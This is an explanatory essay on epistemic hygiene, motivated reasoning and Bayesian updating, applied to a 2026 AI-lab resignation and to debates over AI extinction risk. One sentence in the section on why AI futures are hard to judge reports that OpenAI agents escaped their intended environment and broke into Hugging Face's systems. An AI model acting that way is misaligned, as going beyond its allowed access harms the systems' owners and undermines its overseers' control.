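# Epistemic hygiene for researchers exposed to emotionally motivated arguments about AI futures

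## What is epistemic hygiene, and why do AI futures test it?

Epistemic hygiene is the set of habits and procedures that protect a person's beliefs, and those they pass on to others, against known sources of error. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) Some of these practices are private, such as writing down a probability before reading the evidence. Others need an institution, such as paying someone to look for flaws in a plan before anybody relies on it. Like handwashing, checking a claim before repeating it protects other people as well as oneself.

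The term "epistemic hygiene" spread from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In a 2009 post there on the ethic of hand-washing, Anna Salamon compared ideas moving through a community to cholera moving through a water supply, and asked which habits might limit the spread of bad ideas as sanitation limits the spread of disease. Much of the case that AI could wipe out humanity also took shape on LessWrong, so the term comes from one side of the dispute. That is little reason to drop it, since many of the practices it covers come from statistics, psychology, weather forecasting and the military.

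People call an argument "emotionally motivated" in two senses, which they often confuse. In the first, a feeling or an interest produced the argument. Someone who fears AI collects reasons to fear it, and someone who owns shares in an AI company collects reasons not to worry, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In the second, the argument persuades by arousing a feeling in the audience, as a frightening advertisement can even if its copywriter was calm. An argument can also be emotionally motivated in only the first sense, such as a dry memo written by a frightened engineer.

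An argument can be emotionally motivated in either sense and still be correct. For example, someone who runs out of a building shouting "fire" is frightened and frightens others, but there may well be a fire.

### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, put his audience at more than 100 million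 overnight.

Coxon's claim was narrower than the headlines. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. By his account, researchers inside the companies can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He was worried about what the race would do later.

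Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making an AI's aims match what people want), replied that he was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc also quotes Hubinger's admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared that remark with an essay Amodei had published the day before, in which "pacing" AI did not mean halting the training of models, whereas Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving them.

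Much of the quarrel that followed was about why people held their beliefs. Some sceptics read talk of extinction as a sales pitch, a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. In October, the science writer Philip Ball offered a subtler version in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that technology companies had cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that "fear sells" and that staff at the leading labs "operate with a religious energy". Other critics examined Coxon's timing and connections. The blogger paddo records their discovery that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread went up. They also made claims about who funds AI-safety fellowships,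 which paddo found weaker.

Coxon anticipated the charge of self-interest. He wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He also explained the other side's conduct by a feeling, "maybe excessive paranoia" inside the labs about OpenAI and China, which he thought helped people justify pushing ahead. paddo interpreted Amodei's agreement as a way of staying in control.

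Some of these diagnoses may be right, but they don't help answer the question about AI. Lambert is more useful when he doesn't rely on psychology. He calls Coxon sincere, but doubts the forecast because people and organisations remain bottlenecks in building models, and because AI that is superhuman at mathematics or programming still has large gaps in intuition and creativity. These reasons don't depend on who gives them, and readers can check them. Hubinger's 10%, by contrast, is a personal estimate, and his post gave no calculation for readers to inspect.

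Whatever produced the thread, it also affected readers' feelings. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That is a fair complaint about their effect, but it isn't evidence for or against extinction.

### Odds, calibration and scores

How much should a resignation like Coxon's change anyone's mind? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

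new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a reader might give a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4, to the claim that a certain lab's safety work is inadequate. (All the numbers here are invented.) The reader thinks a public resignation of this kind would have a 60% chance of happening if the claim were true and a 30% chance if it were false, since worried people sometimes leave adequate labs too. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so the odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 33%.

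Now a senior colleague says that the resigner is right. The reader should not double the odds again, to 50%, because the two worked in the same building and heard many of the same arguments, which makes the colleague's agreement less surprising whether the claim is true or false. If he had a 50% chance of agreeing with the claim true and a 40% chance with it false, the ratio is only 1.25 and the reader's probability should rise to about 38%. Some might think 1.25 is too low, because a head of alignment has his own information and something to lose by admitting that there is no plan. A sceptic who thinks predictions of doom help sell the product would put the ratio nearer to 1. Using a ratio at least lets them express their disagreement about motives as a number.

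The formula has no separate term for fear. A frightening account and a dull one with the same content have the same likelihood ratio, so a reader who changes their beliefs more after the frightening one has made a mistake. A speaker's motive does matter, but in a limited way. If a person would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1, and their statement is not evidence for or against the claim.

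Bayes' rule governs a single change of mind, but judging whether someone's probabilities are good in general requires a record of their forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures a forecaster's errors. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better.

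Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same four events, and three of them happen. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Ana said 90% every time. Her three hits score (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 each and her miss scores (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.84/4 = 0.21. Ben said 70% every time. His hits score 0.09 each and his miss scores 0.49, for an average of 0.76/4 = 0.19. Ben does slightly better because squaring heavily penalizes a confident miss. Someone who knew nothing could score 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

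### Why AI futures are hard to judge

Researchers can't check the largest claims about AI against outcomes the way weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day. Suppose Hubinger's probability of human extinction by 2036 is 10% and a sceptic's is 0.1%. If humanity survives, the sceptic's Brier score will be better by about 0.01, on a single event. Hubinger would have given survival a 90% chance and the sceptic 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is about 1.1, and a careful observer would barely change their mind after waiting a decade. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Hopeful claims have a milder version of this problem, since a promise of abundance by 2050 can be checked, but perhaps only after the person who made it has retired.

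Claims about the nearer future get tested, and the early believers in AI have done well on them. Lambert, who disagrees with many of them about what comes next, grants that they "have been right again and again" about what AI would be able to do. It seems reasonable to give them some credit for that, but it's less clear how much it should count in favor of a forecast of extinction. Such a forecast also assumes that AI systems will escape control and that nobody will stop them, and success at predicting test scores is little evidence for either.

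The theory is also thin. The strongest fears, and some of the strongest hopes, rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes. Without such a framework, people have to guess the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and they can update in opposite directions on the same event. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two interpretations fit what happened. Lambert thinks agents like these are trying to do their assigned task by means nobody knew they had, and he counts that as good news. A reader commented on his essay that the break-in showed a substantial risk of losing control at present capabilities, before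 any self-improvement.

People also don't always mean the same thing by their numbers. An existential catastrophe can be human extinction or a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, and an estimate of one is not an estimate of the other. Lambert complains of this confusion in an essay in Interconnects. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives one of the direst warnings about AI, yet *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, warns against relying on "p(doom)", a person's stated probability of disaster. One person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't, and these views call for different responses.

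High stakes make these problems more serious. Whether the chance of rain is 0.1% or 10% hardly matters, but if those figures are the chance that everyone dies, the first is a remote worry and the second is an emergency. People have to decide how to respond using evidence that can hardly distinguish between the two.

### Fear, hope, status and money

If feelings about AI all pulled one way, a reader could try to subtract them. They don't.

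Alarm about AI is no longer a minority view among researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most capable models). The figure deserves attention, but it groups people who want a slower pace with people who want a halt. It also measures what researchers want done, and someone can want a slower pace because of fraud or job losses without expecting extinction.

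Other surveys show how much researchers' answers depend on the question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers told "a very different story" from one about existential threat. AI Impacts, a group that polls the field every few years, asked researchers directly for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and half of them said 5% or more. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking the question in that form promotes the idea. They are right that wording matters, since the share of respondents in that survey who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38%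 to 51% depending on the wording. But even 38% is a large share. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad.

The same person often feels both hope and fear about AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that begins with a "dramatically better future" and then turns to the risk that AI will exceed anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, explaining that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fear can also lead people to favor speed. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury responded to calls for a pause by saying that "the Chinese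 won't pause".

Financial motives are just as hard to interpret. According to *Slow the AI race?* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, optimism about AI had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, which gives many people a reason to find the case for slowing down unconvincing. Sceptics see the opposite incentive, because they think talk of doom inflates valuations. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but still holds equity in OpenAI, so one could attribute a financial motive to him in either direction. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), their attack on the pessimists, on the website of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. It opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They plainly have something to defend, but their charge that stories of doom are unfalsifiable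 is serious, and it would be just as serious from someone with no company.

Status is a harder motive to see than money because nobody has to declare it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* describes people in Silicon Valley trading p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards". Either a high or a low number can make someone look serious, depending on the circle they are in.

Working relationships can also affect what researchers say and believe. When so many lab employees came out in agreement with Coxon, a writer at Zeteo asked what had taken them so long. Part of the answer may be that people who speak up can lose their jobs and friends. The proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* treats a pledge to pause as a personal risk for whoever signs it, and would make the pledge conditional. One Anthropic safety researcher, whose reply to Coxon appears in the archive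 of the newsletter The Code, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down". The researcher stays in the hope of making extinction less likely. That may be true, but a person would also need to believe it to keep the job.

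## Do wishes and fears distort how people weigh evidence?

A safety researcher who stays at Anthropic hoping to make extinction less likely has a reason to want that hope to be well founded. Psychologists have studied for decades how such desires affect judgement. In their experiments, wanting something to be true usually shifts people's judgement somewhat but doesn't determine it. They still dispute how much of the shift comes from the desire and how much from ordinary differences in what people already believe.

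### Kunda's account

Much of this research builds on *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Both kinds of goal affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing which memories a person recalls, which explanations they construct, and which standards they apply to the evidence. People with an accuracy goal use the reasoning steps that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

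Suppose an engineer hopes that her company's safety plan is good enough, and a colleague sends her a critique of it. She remembers two earlier false alarms but not a third alarm that turned out to be real. She looks for replies to the critique and reads them before she has finished it. When she goes back to it, she checks the sample size, wonders about the author's last job and finds a real flaw in the second experiment. She would have accepted a favourable report with the same flaw. She hasn't lied to herself, and everything she noticed may be true.

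In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed that people scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely. They had students test their own saliva for a made-up enzyme condition, using a test strip that was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant good health, and others that it meant a risk of disease. The students facing bad news took longer to accept the result, and more of them repeated the test.

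Kunda held, though, that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that looks reasonable. The engineer who wants to believe in the safety plan could convince herself that it works if the tests were few and hard to interpret, but not if it had failed every test.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the following 35 years of research, which supports some parts of the account better than others. The evidence for selective memory is weak, with people remembering congenial facts only a little better on average and results varying a lot between studies. Selective search is more common, and occurs even among clinical psychologists making diagnoses. Both are hard to interpret, because partisans may also study and remember the other side's best points in order to answer them. If seeking out unwelcome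 evidence and avoiding it can both count as signs of bias, neither is a good test of it. The clearest support is for biased evaluation, where people rate the same kind of evidence more highly when they like its conclusion.

Hutmacher and colleagues found that the mechanism behind motivated reasoning is unsettled. People may reason differently about unwelcome evidence, for example by comparing a politician they like with other politicians but one they dislike with an ideal. Or they may think more about unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence with little thought. Researchers also disagree about whether people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Some critics think the apparent difference comes from the statistics of the experiments.

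It is also unclear what triggers motivated reasoning. Kunda thought that any wish about the outcome could do it. A rival view is that a wish matters mainly when it involves a person's sense of who they are. A coffee drinker might doubt a study that says coffee is bad for the heart because they don't want to lose the pleasure, or because they think of themselves as a coffee drinker. If the rival view is right, shares in an AI company might distort a researcher's judgement less than a reputation for having seen the danger coming or for staying level-headed. This is a guess, since the experiments in the review are about topics such as politics and health.

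### Are clever people better at fooling themselves?

If the need for a justification limits how far people can believe what they want, those who are good at producing justifications should be able to go further wrong. Yale law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this, and their result became one of the best-known findings in the field.

They gave Americans a short test of numeracy (skill with numbers) and then the results of an invented study. In the neutral version the study was about a skin cream for rashes:

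| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the people who used the cream improved (223 of 298), against about 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128), so the cream did harm. A hasty reader notices the 223 and concludes that the cream works, without comparing the rates. Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of gun control and crime. By swapping the labels, Kahan's team could make either conclusion correct, and so could choose whether the correct answer agreed with a participant's politics.

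Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. They also did better on the gun control problem when the right answer suited their side, but when it didn't, they were no more likely to be right than people who had scored badly on the numeracy test. The most numerate Democrats and Republicans therefore disagreed most about what the table showed. Kahan's explanation was that numerate people do the harder calculation only when the easy answer is unwelcome.

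Other teams had trouble reproducing Kahan's finding that numeracy makes motivated reasoning worse. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning but no sign that numeracy made it worse. By 2023, one independent team, in Australia, had replicated Kahan's result, six had failed to, and three had mixed results. Kahan and a co-author replied that the failures came from small convenience samples that didn't represent the American public.

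Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, from a panel that represents the US population. Before recruitment, one of the original authors agreed that the panel was good enough. They also recorded their analysis plan in advance. Each participant got one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The table used Kahan's own numbers.

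People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the table right when the right answer suited their political identity. But numeracy helped almost equally whether that answer was welcome (a coefficient of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110). On gun control, the topic Kahan studied, less numerate people did 19 points better when the answer was welcome, while more numerate people did only 2 points better. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, but it could be due to chance, as could a slight lean in Kahan's direction on taxes.

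Studies from Britain mostly agree. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, showed each participant two invented studies of carbon regulation, one in which emissions fell and one in which they rose. People's attitudes to regulation influenced how they read the data, and numeracy did not change the strength of this effect. More numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies disagreed, however. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, had 504 people rate nearly 5,000 news messages and examined two forms of mental self-control. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition, was if anything associated with slightly less bias on political topics. Results for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were inconclusive.

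So the idea that clever people rationalise better is a poor reason to discount a technically skilled person's views on AI. There is equally little reason to assume that skill has removed their bias, since the 9-point gap in the American study was about as wide among numerate people as among the rest. All these tables also had a right answer that people could work out with a few minutes of arithmetic. Forecasts about superintelligence can't be worked out this way, so it is hard to say how much numeracy helps people judge them.

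### Bias, or a different opinion of the source?

Most experiments can't separate the effect of wanting something to be true from the effect of already believing it, because the two so often go together. For example, a Democrat who misreads a table suggesting that gun control doesn't work may want it to work, but probably also believes, from years of reading, that it does, and may take the table for a misprint or a fluke.

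*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) argues that most research on climate opinion cannot distinguish people who are protecting a belief from people who are trying to be accurate but distrust the source of the evidence. In one experiment it discusses, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats, and also Republicans who knew little about the subject, but not well-informed Republicans. The usual interpretation is that the well-informed Republicans were protecting a belief, but the data would look the same if they were trying to get the answer right and placed little trust in climate scientists.

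It is easy to underestimate how far trust alone can drive people apart. Suppose two readers each give a danger a 50% chance of being real, and then see the same warning. One thinks the source 80% likely to be reliable, and the other 20%. A reliable source warns when the danger is real and never when it isn't. An unreliable one warns half the time regardless. If r is the chance that the source is reliable, then:

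chance of a warning if the danger is real = r + (1 − r)/2

chance of a warning if it is not = (1 − r)/2

For the trusting reader, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, so even odds become 9:1, or 90%. For the distrustful reader, they are 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio is 1.5, so even odds become 3:2, or 60%. Both readers started at even odds, read the same words and followed Bayes' rule exactly, yet they now differ by 30 percentage points, even though neither wanted a particular answer.

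The warning should also change what they think of the source. Suppose two other readers both give the source a 50% chance of being reliable, but one thinks the danger is 90% likely and the other 10%. After the warning, the first reader's trust in the source rises to about 64%. The second reader's falls to about 17%, because a warning about something they consider so improbable is more likely to come from a source that warns at random. This is correct reasoning from the second reader's starting point, even if it looks to others like blaming the source for an unwelcome message. Their estimate of the danger still rises, from 10% to 25%. If a reader's estimate stays the same or falls, something else must explain it, though not necessarily a motive. As Druckman and McGrath point out, a person who thinks a speaker has hostile interests may reasonably infer the opposite of what the speaker says.

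Much of the quarrel over Jacob Coxon's resignation fits this pattern. A reader who discounts the warning as marketing may be wrong that it is marketing without being biased about the risk. Such a reader might take the same argument seriously from someone outside the industry, whereas a change of speaker won't help a reader who can't bear the conclusion.

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether it is a fault to be harder on unwelcome evidence. If a person formed their views carefully, evidence against those views is more likely to contain a mistake, so it makes sense to look for one. Hutmacher and colleagues counter that people often choose whom to trust because they like what those people say. Beliefs formed this way are part of the problem, and agreeing with them doesn't make evidence more credible. An experiment can show whether people follow Bayes' rule, but not whether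 their starting beliefs were justified.

The objection doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because some experiments do separate what people want from what they believe. In a 2024 study described by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto asked people whether a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study, some of them without knowing its results. Belief and preference each affected the ratings independently. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured what people already believed about their topic, and accounting for those beliefs shrank the advantage of a politically friendly answer only from 9.3 points to 8.1.

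Druckman and McGrath single out an experiment that changed participants' goal. Participants read about an American energy law endorsed by the Democrats, by the Republicans or by nobody, depending on their group. They generally supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did, but the endorsements made no difference to those who expected to have to justify their position. If people had used the endorsements only as information about the law's quality, the endorsements should still have had some influence on those who were trying to be accurate. However, this was one law in one survey, and few people outside a survey expect to have to justify their views.

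### What dread does to perception

Researchers can separate a wish from a belief more cleanly by assigning the wish at random. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) did this with electric shocks. Sixty people in an Amsterdam laboratory watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it leaned left or right, with a bonus for accuracy. Before each round, they learned which direction was dangerous. If the pattern leaned that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Participants had set the shock's strength themselves, at a level they rated 7 to 9 on a ten-point pain scale.

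Participants identified the safe pattern correctly 72.3% of the time and the pattern that signalled a possible shock 68.6% of the time. Their answers could not prevent the shock, so the sensible course was to report what they saw. The dangerous direction also changed between rounds, so a fixed belief about left and right cannot explain the difference.

Three more experiments, run online, replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task:

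| Threat | Task | People | Accuracy lost when the pattern was a threatening one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | One tilted pattern | 60 | 4.1 points |
| Loss of money | One tilted pattern | 221 | 16.5 points |
| Loss of money | Eight patterns in a row | 426 | 4.3 points |
| Loss of money | More red dots or more blue? | 407 | 8.5 points |

Across all four, accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones, a gap of 8.3 points. Engelmann and colleagues warn against applying that figure to other settings, since it varied fourfold across the settings they tested.

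In every experiment, the bias grew as the pattern got harder to read. With the shocks, it was statistically clear only for the hardest patterns, where it reached about 8 points. We would expect this from Kunda's limit, because people can more easily see what they want when the evidence is ambiguous.

Participants in these experiments wished to escape something bad. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the researchers described the same kind of payment either as a loss to avoid or as a gain to hope for. People showed wishful thinking about losses but leaned towards pessimism about gains. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly used prizes, which may be why their results were so mixed. People who reported more anxiety also showed more wishful thinking. The tendency was fairly stable within a person, though a minority had the opposite tendency and saw threats that weren't there.

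Money did little to correct the bias. Raising the bonus for a correct answer, in one experiment from 5 pence to £10, made people slower and, by their own account, more focused, but no less biased. The exception was the dot task, where people could take their time and count, and a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who worked harder because of it. Caring about the truth seems to help when people can do something to find it.

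These results are a problem for theories in which people trade truth against comfort. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes one such theory, named after Pascal's argument that belief in God is a good bet. In this model, the mind first uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is, then unconsciously adopts the one with the highest expected value. Suppose someone's mind gives climate change a 20% probability, and believing in it is worth 10 to them if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected value of believing is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If believing that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of only 2, the person will believe in climate change even though their mind has judged it improbable. An oil executive, for whom disbelief is worth more, might reject climate change even if they thought it much more probable.

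Unlike most theories of motivated reasoning, the model specifies where a motive enters. But if people really made this calculation, larger stakes should produce larger distortions, and higher rewards for accuracy should produce smaller ones. Engelmann and colleagues built a similar model, tested both predictions and found little support for either. When they raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, people felt more anxious, but their wishful thinking hardly changed. The presence of a threat mattered more than its size. It would therefore be rash to assume that extinction must produce the largest bias because it is the largest stake.

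### When fear raises the alarm

Fear can also push estimates up. In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper account of someone's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. The story raised their estimates for all the causes, including those unrelated to it. A cheerful story lowered them. The readers had learned nothing about the other dangers, and seem to have treated their mood as information about the risks.

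The particular emotion also matters, even among unpleasant ones. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted a national sample of 973 Americans to dwell on what made them either afraid or angry about terrorism. The frightened group gave higher estimates of future risks and planned more precautions than the angry group. On this evidence, someone angered by an article about reckless AI companies might judge the danger smaller than someone frightened by it.

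Fear can make people overrate a danger in one experiment and overlook it in another, perhaps because the situations differ. In the studies by Johnson and Tversky and by Lerner, a general feeling affected estimates of many risks. In Amsterdam, the threat depended on a single question, the participant could do nothing about it, and a comforting answer was available. Kunda's 1987 experiment was similar to the Amsterdam one. She gave people an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee, and so had the most to fear, found it less convincing than women who drank little, while men showed no such difference. The heavy drinkers' doubts appeared only when the article described the disease as serious.

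Health campaigners have long worried that people will dismiss a warning because it frightens them. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that frightened people try to control the danger if they think they can do something effective about it. Otherwise they try to control their fear, by changing the subject or deciding that the warning is overblown.

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by frightening people, partly supports the idea that fear distorts how people weigh evidence. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they told people what to do, and the team identified no circumstances in which they backfired. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok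 had reached a less favourable conclusion from a much smaller set of studies, which varied both how threatening a message was and how capable people felt of responding. In those studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could act on it.

The two analyses agree more than they appear to. Frightening messages usually persuade, but they persuade less when the audience feels helpless. Both analyses rest mostly on health messages, where the remedy is to stop smoking or book a test. A warning that AI may kill everyone within ten years gives an ordinary reader much less to do, so it would probably produce more denial than an anti-smoking poster does, though perhaps still more alarm than denial. The researchers were also measuring persuasion, so a fear appeal about a harmless chemical would count as a success if people stopped buying it.

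An observer therefore can't tell from somebody's fear of AI whether their estimate is too high or too low. People who call the pessimists hysterical can cite Johnson and Tversky, and people who say the optimists are in denial can cite the research on coffee drinkers.

### Herd's argument about AI risk

Seth Herd studied the brain basis of cognitive biases for a US intelligence research programme before he moved to AI alignment in 2022. In an essay for others in the field, he argues that motivated reasoning and related biases have made nearly everyone in the debate too confident. He doesn't say which side is more wrong. A researcher may be attached to the prospect of a good future, to a theory, or to an image of themselves as someone willing to face the possibility of doom.

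Herd mainly argues that small biases add up. An experiment usually measures one step, such as how people rate a piece of evidence, and finds a bias of around 10%. But someone who thinks about AI for years also chooses what to read, what to remember and how to frame the question, and relies on colleagues who have made similar choices. If the bias at each step carries over to the next, the total could be large even though each bias is small.

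He puts rough numbers on this by treating each bias as a false likelihood ratio. For a typical careful scientist, he guesses 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for choosing evidence, 1.12 for evaluating it and 1.1 for remembering it. He then applies all four again to account for other people's influence. The product is nearly 2.9, which he cuts to 2.3 because the biases won't all push in the same direction. A claim that deserves 50% confidence would then feel 70% likely. For the average participant in a psychology experiment he gets 86%, and for someone in an echo chamber 97%.

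This is an argument rather than a measurement, and Herd says repeatedly that the figures are very rough. Some steps are doubtful even as rough estimates. People who rate a congenial study 12% higher on a questionnaire don't necessarily treat it as 12% stronger evidence. The biases may also overlap. A person who reads mostly congenial articles has few uncongenial ones to judge harshly, so multiplying the two effects could count the same distortion twice. Herd found no usable data on framing, and assumed that social influence roughly matches a person's own bias.

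Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, broke an AI catastrophe into six steps that must all happen, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and put the chance of doom above 90%. Multiplying a string of probabilities produces a small number, so the result depends heavily on whether one multiplies the steps to disaster or the steps to safety. Herd, who gives this example, suspects that each man's framing helped produce his conclusion. But each may just as easily have chosen the framing that fitted what he already had reason to think, and the two documents don't show which came first.

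Herd's factors can also be applied to the two earlier forecasts of extinction, Evan Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%. If each forecaster is as biased towards his own side as Herd's careful scientist, the corrected figures are about 4.6% and 0.23%. These are still twenty times apart, so bias explains little of the disagreement. With the factor for an average experimental participant (6.6), the figures become 1.7% and 0.7%, which is hardly a disagreement. Nobody has measured which factor is right for people who work on AI.

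## Does argument drive people to extremes?

Seth Herd guessed, without measurements, that other people distort a researcher's judgement about as much as the researcher's own wishes do. Psychologists have measured how people's views change when they read or hear opposing arguments, and when they talk with people who already agree with them. Discussion among people who agree often makes them more extreme, while opposing arguments rarely do unless they are insulting.

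### The death-penalty experiment

Psychologists call it attitude polarization when a person's view grows more extreme after they see mixed or opposing evidence. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment demonstrating it in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion.

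The students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. On average, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it, so reading the same two studies had apparently widened their disagreement.

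The two groups moved apart only after reading about a study's methods and the criticisms of it. Before that, each student saw a short card with the study's result, and both groups reported moving in the direction of that result. Kunda's account would predict this, since people need material to build a justification.

However, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked the students how much their beliefs had changed instead of comparing their beliefs before and after, and people turn out to be bad at judging how much they have changed. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Greitemeyer (2014) gave 662 students two invented studies, one finding that violent video games increase aggression and one finding no effect. Those who already believed in the effect said they had become more convinced of it, and sceptics said they had become less convinced. But he also asked for their opinion before and after, on a scale from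 −5 to 5, and both groups had moved towards the middle. The believers' average fell from 2.42 to 2.02, and the sceptics' rose from −0.97 to −0.65.

Some of that movement may be a statistical artefact, because people who happen to give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever they read in between. Greitemeyer had no comparison group that read nothing. Still, his before-and-after numbers show no sign of polarization.

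Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence occasionally moves people from a moderate position to an extreme one. They noted that this is easy to confuse with a different change, in which someone with no opinion forms a moderate one. In their data, attitude changes seemed to come from simply thinking about the topic rather than from the new evidence.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original procedure exactly with 118 people online and got almost the same results as in 1979. Supporters and opponents each preferred the study that agreed with them, by similar margins, and each group reported becoming more extreme. So the 1979 result wasn't a fluke or specific to Stanford students in the 1970s.

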